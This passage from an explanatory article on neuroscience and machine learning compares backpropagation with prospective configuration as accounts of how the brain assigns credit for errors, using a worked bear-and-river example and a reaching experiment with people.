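Francioni and colleagues also say that the signals might be part of the brain's moment-to-moment processing rather than instructions for changing synapses. Suppressing the dendrites would disrupt either kind of signal, so the resulting harm to learning doesn't show which kind they are.

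Other recordings have found error signals without showing that each neuron receives its own. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* describes cells in nine mice that responded to errors in predicted reward. Some cells tracked a single error and others a total over several steps. An earlier study, *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, found that activity in the visual cortex fitted models in which neurons encode errors. But models with quite different objectives produced similar signals, so the recordings weren't enough to determine what the brain was optimising.

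Theorists disagree about where the brain would represent error signals. In the model in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026), feedback to the dendrites controls learning, and inhibitory cells limit how varied the error signals can be. Francioni and colleagues' results fit models of this kind fairly well. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* has separate neurons for errors, probably in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. It predicts that adding noise to those neurons will disrupt learning much more than adding the same noise to layer 5. O'Reilly doubts that the cortex keeps error neurons separate from other neurons, because its layers are so densely interconnected.

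### Prospective configuration

Most of these theories assume that the brain should approximate the gradient as closely as it can. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the brain uses a better method, which they call prospective configuration. Neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result.

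Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because its ear is injured. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell. All three weights are 1, so both predictions are 1, but the correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound and the weight from the river to the hidden unit. Lowering the weight from the river also lowers the smell prediction, which was correct. For small steps, the smell prediction falls half as much as the sound prediction.

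In a predictive coding network, the hidden activity can change before the weights do. With both outputs fixed at their correct values, the activity settles at ⅔, where the sum of the squared errors is smallest. At that level the smell is stronger than the hidden unit predicts, so the network raises the weight to the smell and lowers the other two. The increase offsets most of the damage to the smell prediction, which falls only a seventh as much as the sound prediction.

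The University of Oxford's *New research shows that the way the brain learns is different* (2024) says that the missing sound doesn't interfere with the bear's knowledge of the smell. But in the example some interference remains, though much less than with backpropagation.

Some researchers nudge the output only slightly to stay close to backpropagation, treating large changes in activity as a flaw. Song and colleagues argue that this has weakened the method. In their simulations, they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network updated its weights after every example, had little data, or had to alternate between tasks. Its advantage also grew with depth in simple networks.

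These conditions resemble an animal's life more than normal training does. But the experiments were small, and the advantage may not hold on harder problems, since nudging worked better in Kerjan and colleagues' tests on shrunken ImageNet photographs. Song and colleagues accept that letting the activity settle takes a lot of computation, but cite a version that is about as fast as backpropagation.

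They also compared the theory with experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, some participants felt the blue background's force while the background was red, and this changed how they moved the next time the background was blue.

In a small network trained with backpropagation, the hidden unit for the blue context was inactive on that trial, so none of its outgoing weights changed. With prospective configuration, the force activated the unit, which let the network learn about the blue context. Unlike backpropagation, prospective configuration reproduced the participants' behaviour.

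This supports the idea that people use feedback to work out which situation they are in before they learn from it, but it is weaker evidence about how their synapses change. Other researchers had already explained the behaviour with statistical models that infer the context, and a larger network trained with backpropagation might also learn to infer it. Rafal Bogacz, who led the research, told the University of Oxford that there is still "a big gap" between these abstract models and the known anatomy of the brain.

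Like backpropagation, prospective configuration sends errors through feedback connections and changes the weights by gradient descent, but it uses the gradient of the network's energy after the activity has settled. Song and colleagues note that if synapses change while the activity is still settling, the earliest changes match backpropagation's and the later ones follow prospective configuration. A brain that learned continuously could therefore use a mix of the two methods.
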